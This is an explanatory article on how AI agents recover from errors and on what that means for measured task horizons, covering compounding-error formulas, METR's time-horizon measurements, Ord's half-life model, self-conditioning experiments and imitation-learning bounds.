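# Error recovery in AI agents and the gap between task horizons and closed-form deduction

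## Deduction without a check, and agents that can test their work

Error recovery means that an AI agent notices and corrects its own mistake before a task ends. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it picks an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result and picks the next action. The length of the tasks that agents can finish has grown quickly. Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, and researchers disagree about how agents manage to finish them. Some think errors compound, so accuracy at each step limits how long a task an agent can finish. Others think agents that correct their errors can finish tasks far longer than that accuracy would otherwise allow. A third group accepts this only for work where feedback is quick and clear.

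Suppose a model is given a logic puzzle about the order in which eight runners finished a race. The clues determine the order, which takes ten inferences to work out, and the model answers in one go. At the fourth inference it treats "two places behind" as "one place behind", and the next six inferences all build on the misplaced runner. Nothing alerts the model to the mistake, and its final order is wrong. Now suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a program that calculates delivery dates, and its first edit is also wrong. The agent runs the project's tests, and one fails with an error message that gives the line of code and a date that is one day late. The agent undoes the edit and tries another, which passes.

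The puzzle is an example of closed-form deduction, in which the premises fix the answer and the model works it out without running or looking up anything. Researchers often generate such problems by machine. The model can reread and revise its reasoning, but this is unaided self-correction, because it gets no outside information about whether it was right. In the bug fix, the model gets environment feedback, which is information returned after an action, such as an error message, a test result or a changed screen. This feedback can be incomplete, since a test catches only the faults it covers, but it comes from outside the model's reasoning.

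A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first action to last; many papers call it a "trajectory" or "trace". A step is either one agent turn, made up of a thought and an action, or one inference in a deduction. The per-step error rate, *e*, is the chance that a step goes wrong, whether or not the agent later corrects it, and per-step accuracy is 1 − *e*. Recovery is the agent's own correction of an error within the same run. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of errors that the agent corrects this way, so an agent that makes ten errors and corrects eight has a recovery rate of 0.8. The wrong edit to the delivery program therefore counts towards *e* even though the run succeeded.

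### The compounding baseline

Suppose that every step has the same chance *e* of going wrong, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the result. A task of *n* steps then succeeds only when all *n* steps go right:

P(success) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With 99% accuracy per step, a model gets the ten-step puzzle right about 90% of the time. With 90% accuracy it manages only 35%. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set the formula equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

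*n*₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*

The approximation holds because ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e* when *e* is small. At 99% accuracy the 50% length is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693.

Even without error correction, small gains in per-step accuracy produce large gains in task length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the length tenfold. A chart that shows task length rising sharply as accuracy approaches 100% is therefore not evidence of recovery, since an agent that never corrected anything would produce the same chart. Length grows faster than per-step accuracy predicts only if it grows faster than 0.69/*e*, where *e* is the per-step error rate.

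An agent that errs on one step in a hundred and still finishes half of its 300-step tasks would have a task horizon more than four times the baseline. Recovery is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Errors may be concentrated in a few failed runs, which would violate the assumption that they are independent. Some errors may also be harmless even if uncorrected, such as a needless search or clumsy but correct code.

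The word "step" also refers to very different amounts of work. One inference in a puzzle may be as small as "Anna beat Ben and Ben beat Carl, so Anna beat Carl", while one turn of a coding agent may contain a page of reasoning, dozens of such inferences and a hundred lines of new code. An error rate of 1% per inference is therefore not equivalent to 1% per turn, nor is a 69-step deduction as long as a 69-step agent run. The formula is useful for comparing an agent with itself as its error rate changes, provided that the unit stays the same, but not for ranking deduction against agent work by the number of steps in each.

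### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely cited figures on task length come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and are measured in human working time rather than steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

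The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

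Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a sixth if β is 0.77. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

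Because *h* and β together determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors warns that improvement on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon. The author also says a 99% horizon can't be measured with present data, because it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

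A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, makes this distinction explicit and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a five-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five hours. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a longer task. Its example of a real multi-hour task is the repeated debugging of a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Long tasks of this kind give an agent many occasions to recover from errors.

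A 50% success rate can also combine very different results on individual tasks. METR had estimated a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on the number of steps and a constant chance of error at each, tasks of similar length would not split so sharply. Some tasks require something that a given model cannot do, so a second attempt does not help.

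Human time and agent steps need not move together. METR attributes the agents' speed partly to their taking fewer actions than people, since they often write code in one shot and need to look up less. If a newer model finishes a two-hour task in forty steps where its predecessor needed eighty, the compounding formula implies that its horizon in human time doubles, with no change in *e* and no recovery. Comparing a horizon with 0.69/*e* therefore requires knowing how many steps the agent took.

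### Current horizons and their error bars

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which re-estimated time horizons on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
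| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

METR's newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update it published on 20 November 2026. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures reached the press through The Information. Faisal (2026) repeats them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and adds that models still fell short on tasks that call for judgment.

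METR calculates the intervals in the table by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation thousands of times on random samples of its own tasks and runs to see how much the result varies. The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the strongest models fail few of the tasks, which leaves little evidence to distinguish a 10-hour model from a 30-hour one. With the 228-task set, METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The November set includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. This problem predates the November set, since in January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

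The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. If the tasks are too easy or too hard, every model's horizon shifts in the same direction and the slope stays about the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

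The choice of tasks matters more. Kwa and colleagues measured one doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (interval 166 to 240 days). For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days, METR's later figure, on the enlarged set, with largely the same models in both calculations. Since 2024, the enlarged set gives 89 days. The November update's figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between the 131-day and 89-day estimates, so it does not clearly show a speed-up or a slowdown. If Fithian (2026) is right in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, a doubling may not be equally hard at every length.

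All of these figures apply to well-specified tasks that a computer can mostly score. In the note for METR, horizons for computer work that depends on reading a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who calculated horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures more than thirty times higher.

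On the tasks METR measures, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Under the compounding formula, if every error were fatal and agents took the same number of steps per hour of human work, the per-step error rate would also have to fall tenfold in that year, for instance from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand. If it fell by less, something else has helped lengthen the tasks agents can complete.

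Kwa and colleagues name greater reliability, better logical reasoning, better use of tools and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes as possible reasons for longer task horizons. To examine the last of these, they read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The sample also includes only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent recovered from a mistake and succeeded.

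## The view that errors compound and per-step accuracy sets the limit

The best-known argument that errors compound was about chatbots rather than agents. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is the compounding formula again. When *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

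The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning a bad token is equally likely whatever came before it, and that they are irreversible. LeCun acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The diagram beside the formula builds in irreversibility. It shows the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible texts, and a text that leaves the small tree can't re-enter it.

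How much this rules out depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer may include a mistake that the model notices and fixes, that mistake doesn't leave the tree. *e* then covers only the errors that the model fails to repair, and that rate could be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that a model that reasons in writing before it answers can revise a wrong result, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

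Fridman asked whether a model's answers might return to the truth, since it is well represented in the training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that the possible prompts vastly outnumber those. This is a good reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, but it leaves open whether a model can recover from those errors.

Another reply, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), disputes the constant error rate. It argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key and have a 1% error rate, while the others have a 0.001% error rate. The answer would be right about 81% of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 attempts if every token had a 1% error rate. Errors still compound in this model, but with the number of difficult decisions rather than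 the number of words. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes to settle the matter by testing whether a model with some chance of recovery at each step fits real success rates better, but has no results yet.

### Long calculations and logic puzzles

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) as evidence. *Faith and Fate* tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of closed-form deduction: multiplying large numbers, solving logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a row to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data, but it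 still failed on larger ones.

The researchers broke each problem into a graph of intermediate results. This let them separate new mistakes from correct operations on a value that was already wrong, and they usually found more of the second kind. In the race puzzle, the misplaced runner likewise makes later correct steps give wrong results. But errors did not always lead to a wrong answer. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to the models having memorised the products, not to their having corrected the errors.

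They also derived a limit on success that, unlike LeCun's formula, allows for recovery. Suppose a model applies the same operation repeatedly. At each step it goes wrong with probability *e*, and if it is already wrong it returns to the right value with probability at most *c*. Let *s*ₙ be the chance that it has the right value after *n* steps. It either had the right value one step earlier and kept it, or had a wrong one and recovered:

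*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *e*) · *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c* · (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

As *n* grows, the upper limit on success approaches *c* / (*c* + *e*). Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is much smaller than *e*, because a model working from a wrong value can reach the right one only by luck. If *e* is 1% and *c* is 0.01%, the limit falls to about 1% on very long problems. If *c* is 10%, it never falls below about 91%. (*c* is a chance per step, so it differs from the recovery rate *r*.) The pessimistic conclusion depends on *c* being tiny, which is a reasonable assumption for a multiplication that nobody checks but much less so for a program with a test suite.

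Newer models also lose accuracy on long, repetitive calculations, though perhaps for a different reason. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1. For most tasks, they could predict accuracy from two fitted numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. In their account, small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. If this account is right, models can combine steps, though unreliably, whereas Dziri and colleagues had suspected that models cannot properly combine them at all.

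### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the compounding argument to agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate on METR's tasks. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, with length measured in minutes of human working time. He suggested that the rate is constant because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them makes the whole attempt fail.

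Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If *T*₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the length at which an agent succeeds with some other probability *p*, set the formula equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

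*t* = *T*₅₀ · ln *p* / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Length as a share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32, about a third | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 0.15, about a seventh | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 0.0145, about one-seventieth | just under 9 min |

AI agents' 99% horizon therefore takes about six doublings to reach the current length of their 50% horizon. That is three and a half to four years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, or just under two years at METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

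Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one fitted parameter instead of two. Ord ran no formal test and called the results "merely suggestive". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the exponential model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. The difference is within the margin of error, but the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The constant hazard rate that the exponential model assumes implies a ratio of only about three. Ord has since concluded that hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

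An outside test gives the model some support. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same one-parameter exponential curve to success on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. When the problems were grouped by human solving time into four, five or six bins, the curve explained over 98% of the variation in GPT-5.4's average success. With seven or eight bins, the figure fell to between 85% and 89%. The estimated half-life also changed, from 3.8 hours with five bins to five hours with eight. Many smooth downward curves would fit five or six averages well, so this is weak evidence for an exponential specifically.

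Even a perfect fit would not justify Ord's inference that current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". METR records only whether each run succeeded, so a failure rate fitted to its data leaves out every error that an agent made and then corrected. Suppose one agent makes an error for every 100 minutes of human work and never corrects any, while another makes ten times as many errors and corrects 90% of them. Both make one uncorrected error per 100 minutes, so they have the same success curve, with a half-life of 69 minutes. The curve reflects the unrecovered-error rate, *e*(1 − *r*), where *e* is the chance of an error per step and *r* is the fraction of errors that the agent corrects. Estimating *e* and *r* separately requires examining what the agent did during each run.

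The same ambiguity affects the trend over time. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) points out that halving the hazard rate throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled every 212 and 213 days respectively, so newer agents seem to have had a hazard rate lower by the same factor at every stage of a task. Agents could have halved their hazard rate by making half as many errors, or by recovering from 90% of them instead of 80%.

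### Execution without planning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from LeCun's assumptions but reach the more hopeful conclusion that even shrinking gains in per-step accuracy can sustain exponential growth in task length. They use the compounding formula only as an illustration, and they test experimentally whether per-step accuracy stays constant.

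The experiment isolates execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning.

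All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge. The measure of success counts any mistake as failure, even if the model later corrects it.

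The models did worse than the compounding formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each addition against the model's previous total, right or wrong, so an early mistake did not make later correct additions count as errors. They considered whether the growing length of the conversation was distracting the models, or whether seeing their earlier mistakes led the models to make more. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors.

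Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct. It fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

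Self-conditioning makes failure more likely than the formula implies, but it can also make an agent appear to recover from errors when it doesn't. For example, an agent might err on 0.5% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps after that, and never correct anything. Over many 100-step runs, its average error rate is about 2.5%, for which the formula gives a 50% horizon of fewer than 30 steps. The actual horizon is 138 steps, because most of the errors occur after a run has already failed. Anyone comparing an agent's horizon with its average error rate could mistake this clustering for error correction.

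### Later tests of self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% on WebShop (a shopping benchmark), and 20% on GAIA (a test of general assistants). They warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it cannot find a better one.

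In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested how failed actions affect Qwen3-8B's success on ALFWorld. They paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. One failed action lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral turns also lowered success, and failed actions lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more. Failures therefore reduce the agent's success, but the effect is small compared with the raw correlation between the two. Without any intervention, the agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions and in 6.7% of those where failures filled at least 40% of the record. Much of that gap may arise because harder tasks produce more failures.

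Other results are mixed. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models acted as controllers for 36 turns, with either their own earlier messages or the correct ones as history. Under an overloaded prompt, models given their own messages drifted from the correct wording within ten turns and never returned to it. Under lighter prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that one error raises the chance of another at the next step, and models the error rate as rising steadily with reasoning depth.

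Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. One possible cause is that training rewarded them for success rather than for likely continuations. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

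Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among the reasoning models, the longest sum that each got right at least 80% of the time was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Since a reasoning model can check its work before answering, this too is an unrecovered-error rate.

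Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check those solutions first. Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. On hard problems from one contest, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new attempts were still similar in structure to the wrong one. A plausible wrong argument about the same problem seems harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

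Asking a model to check itself doesn't reliably help either. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but then ran out of room for text and did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from view worked better, but this suits only tasks in which the latest total contains everything the model needs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit from replacing the conversation with a verified summary. Accuracy stayed high with the summary, but with the full history it fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

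Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested the effect of giving a model correct information from outside. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's history. In all 20 trials, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each new message began with a reminder of the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 trials.

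## The view that correcting errors multiplies the length of task an agent can finish

In Serval's experiment, a reminder of the last correct number was enough for Qwen3-8B to recover. An agent can often get such a reminder by running a test or opening the file it has just changed. An error then delays the agent briefly instead of ruining the whole task. If this is how agents work, the length of task they can finish depends on how many errors they fail to correct, and that length can grow quickly even while their accuracy improves slowly.

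### A model of recovery

Under the compounding formula, a run is either correct so far or ruined. Modeling recovery requires a third state, so that a run can be on track, off track but recoverable, or lost. For example, a run is off track if the agent has edited the wrong file, and lost if it has deleted the only copy of the data it needs.

While the agent is on track, each step has a chance *e* of taking it off track. While it is off track, each step has a chance *c* of repairing the error and a chance *l* of lock-in, after which the agent never corrects it. If neither happens, the agent stays off track for another step. Every detour therefore ends in either repair or lock-in, and the share that ends in repair is the recovery rate:

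*r* = *c* / (*c* + *l*)

A detour lasts 1/(*c* + *l*) steps on average. Call a step productive if it moves the task forward, and suppose that a repair includes redoing the step that went wrong. A productive step then ruins the run only if it goes wrong and the agent never repairs it, which has probability *e*(1 − *r*). Putting this into the compounding formula gives

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

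*n*₅₀ ≈ 0.69 / (*e*(1 − *r*))

where *n* counts productive steps and leaves out detours.

If an agent goes wrong on 2% of productive steps and cannot recover, its 50% length is 34 steps. If it instead has a 40% chance of repair and a 10% chance of lock-in on each step off track, it recovers from 80% of its errors, and its detours last two steps on average. Only 0.4% of productive steps then lead to an unrecovered error, so the 50% length rises to 173 steps, about five times as long. One productive step in 50 starts a two-step detour, which adds only about 4% to the work.

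If the agent then halves its error rate per step from 2% to 1%, and also halves the share of errors it fails to correct from 20% to 10%, the length of task it can finish half the time quadruples to 693 steps. The rise in its accuracy from 98% to 99% would, on its own, suggest that this length had only doubled.

Recovery multiplies the length of task an agent can finish by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 5 when *r* is 80%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. If *r* stays constant, so does the multiplier, and task length grows only as fast as *e* falls. Recovery speeds up that growth only if agents correct a rising share of their errors.

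Lock-in limits success on very long tasks. If *l* is zero, the agent eventually repairs every error, and the chance that it is on track at any moment settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*), the same expression that Dziri and colleagues derived for long calculations. With the figures above, that is 95%, however long the task. If *l* is above zero, success falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same three states with illustrative figures and concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed model of the same type to records of agent runs. The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each move between states depends only on the current state. Every run in the model ends in success or fatal failure.

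Developers can also try to reduce lock-in directly. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of an agent's working text and its environment as the agent works. An agent that gets into trouble can return to an earlier copy and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks across several models.

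### What makes recovery less effective

The formula treats *e* and *r* as independent, but a fall in one can lower the other. Suppose half of the agent's errors are typing slips, of which it corrects 95%, and half are misunderstandings of the task, of which it corrects 65%. Overall it corrects 80%, as before. A newer version makes no slips but misunderstands just as often. Its error rate has halved, but its recovery rate has dropped to 65% because only the harder errors remain. The 50% length rises only from 173 steps to 198.

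Something similar may explain a result that *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls counter-intuitive. In a comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 got 66% of its answers right at first and then corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside information. The strongest model got 94% right at first but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. It still ended with about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5. The result may not apply to agents that can run tests, because tests give them outside information.

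Errors also tend to follow one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs on Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require software tools. With the model and task held constant, an agent that had just departed from the standard sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next call. If one error makes others more likely while the agent tries to recover, *c* falls. In the worked example, cutting *c* from 40% to 10% reduces the recovery rate to 50% and the 50% length from 173 steps to 69.

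Correlation between errors can shorten the tasks an agent can finish, but at a given average error rate it can also lengthen them, as in the earlier example of self-conditioning. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that agents' reliability falls faster with task duration than independent errors would imply, and concludes that errors are positively correlated. But the faster fall could instead mean that later steps are harder to get right, or to repair, than earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the more careful claim that dependence can push the success rate above or below the value given by the compounding formula.

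The recovery rate also does not measure how long recovery takes. If *c* is 4% and *l* is 1%, the agent still corrects 80% of its errors, but the average detour lasts 20 steps instead of two, and the extra work rises from 4% to 40%. An agent limited to 200 steps would then complete only about 143 productive steps on average, so it would usually reach the limit before finishing a 173-step task.

Budgets matter in practice too. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR say they need to spend hundreds of dollars, or even the low thousands, on computation before concluding that a new model cannot do a task. They also tell each agent how much of its budget it has used, because agents without this information often submit their work far too early.

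Looking for errors can cause new ones. Suppose the agent wrongly suspects 2% of its correct steps and breaks a quarter of those when it rewrites them. This adds about half a percentage point to *e* and shortens the 50% length from 173 steps to 139. Real repairs can go wrong as well. If a share *a* of repairs introduces a fresh error, the agent has to recover all over again, and its effective recovery rate is

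*r*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ra*)

With *r* at 80% and *a* at 25%, this comes to 75%, and the 50% length is 138 steps.

### Recoverability in imitation learning

Before language-model agents existed, researchers studied this problem in robots and game-playing programs trained by imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's choices. A program that learns to drive from a good driver is trained on many examples of a car in the middle of its lane and few of a car drifting off the road. Once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation it has not learned to handle, so it may keep making mistakes.

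Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in the task is at most *T*ε. In the worst case, every step after that mistake costs 1, which adds up to *T* at most. The program's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by no more than

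*T* · *T*ε = *T*²ε

so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the cost of errors.

The following year, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the cost can instead grow in proportion to length. Their paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), introduced a training method named DAgger. The program attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it got into, including those that followed its own mistakes. The program then trains on all the answers collected so far and tries again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

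*uT*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the program's own actions lead to, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With ε at 0.1% and *u* at 5, the limit for a 100-step task is 0.5, compared with 10 under the earlier result. For a 200-step task, it is 1, compared with 40.

The better result requires that the program practise in situations its own mistakes lead to, that the expert can say what to do there, and that the program can learn the answers. Mistakes must also be easy to undo. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is as large as *T*, and the total loss again grows with the square of the task's length. Sinha and colleagues likewise expect self-correction to help with long tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

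Both results concern the average amount of work a task takes, while METR scores each run as a success or a failure. An agent could therefore need little work on average and still fail most long tasks if a few of its errors are unrecoverable.

Language models first learn by imitating text, most of which contains none of their own mistakes. Developers then train them by rewarding them for completing tasks, which gives them practice in situations created by their own errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this training could explain why time horizons may have grown faster since 2024. They also warn that the training could provide a one-time gain, after which growth would slow.

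### What METR saw in failed runs

The comparison of failed GPT-4 and o1 runs is Kwa and colleagues' main numerical evidence that agents have become better at adapting to mistakes. The main change was in failures caused by repeating a failed action, which fell from 12 of 31 for GPT-4 to two of 32 for o1. An agent that keeps running the same broken command has almost no chance of repairing the error, however clear the error message. The samples are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally prone to repetition. Most other types of failure changed little. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for four GPT-4 failures and six o1 failures, and faulty reasoning accounted for six and seven.

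The exception was giving up too early, which became twice as common. The researchers also count submitting a solution without checking it as giving up too early. o1 may therefore have responded better to errors it could see while still missing those it had to look for, though the increase may also be because the tasks it failed were harder.

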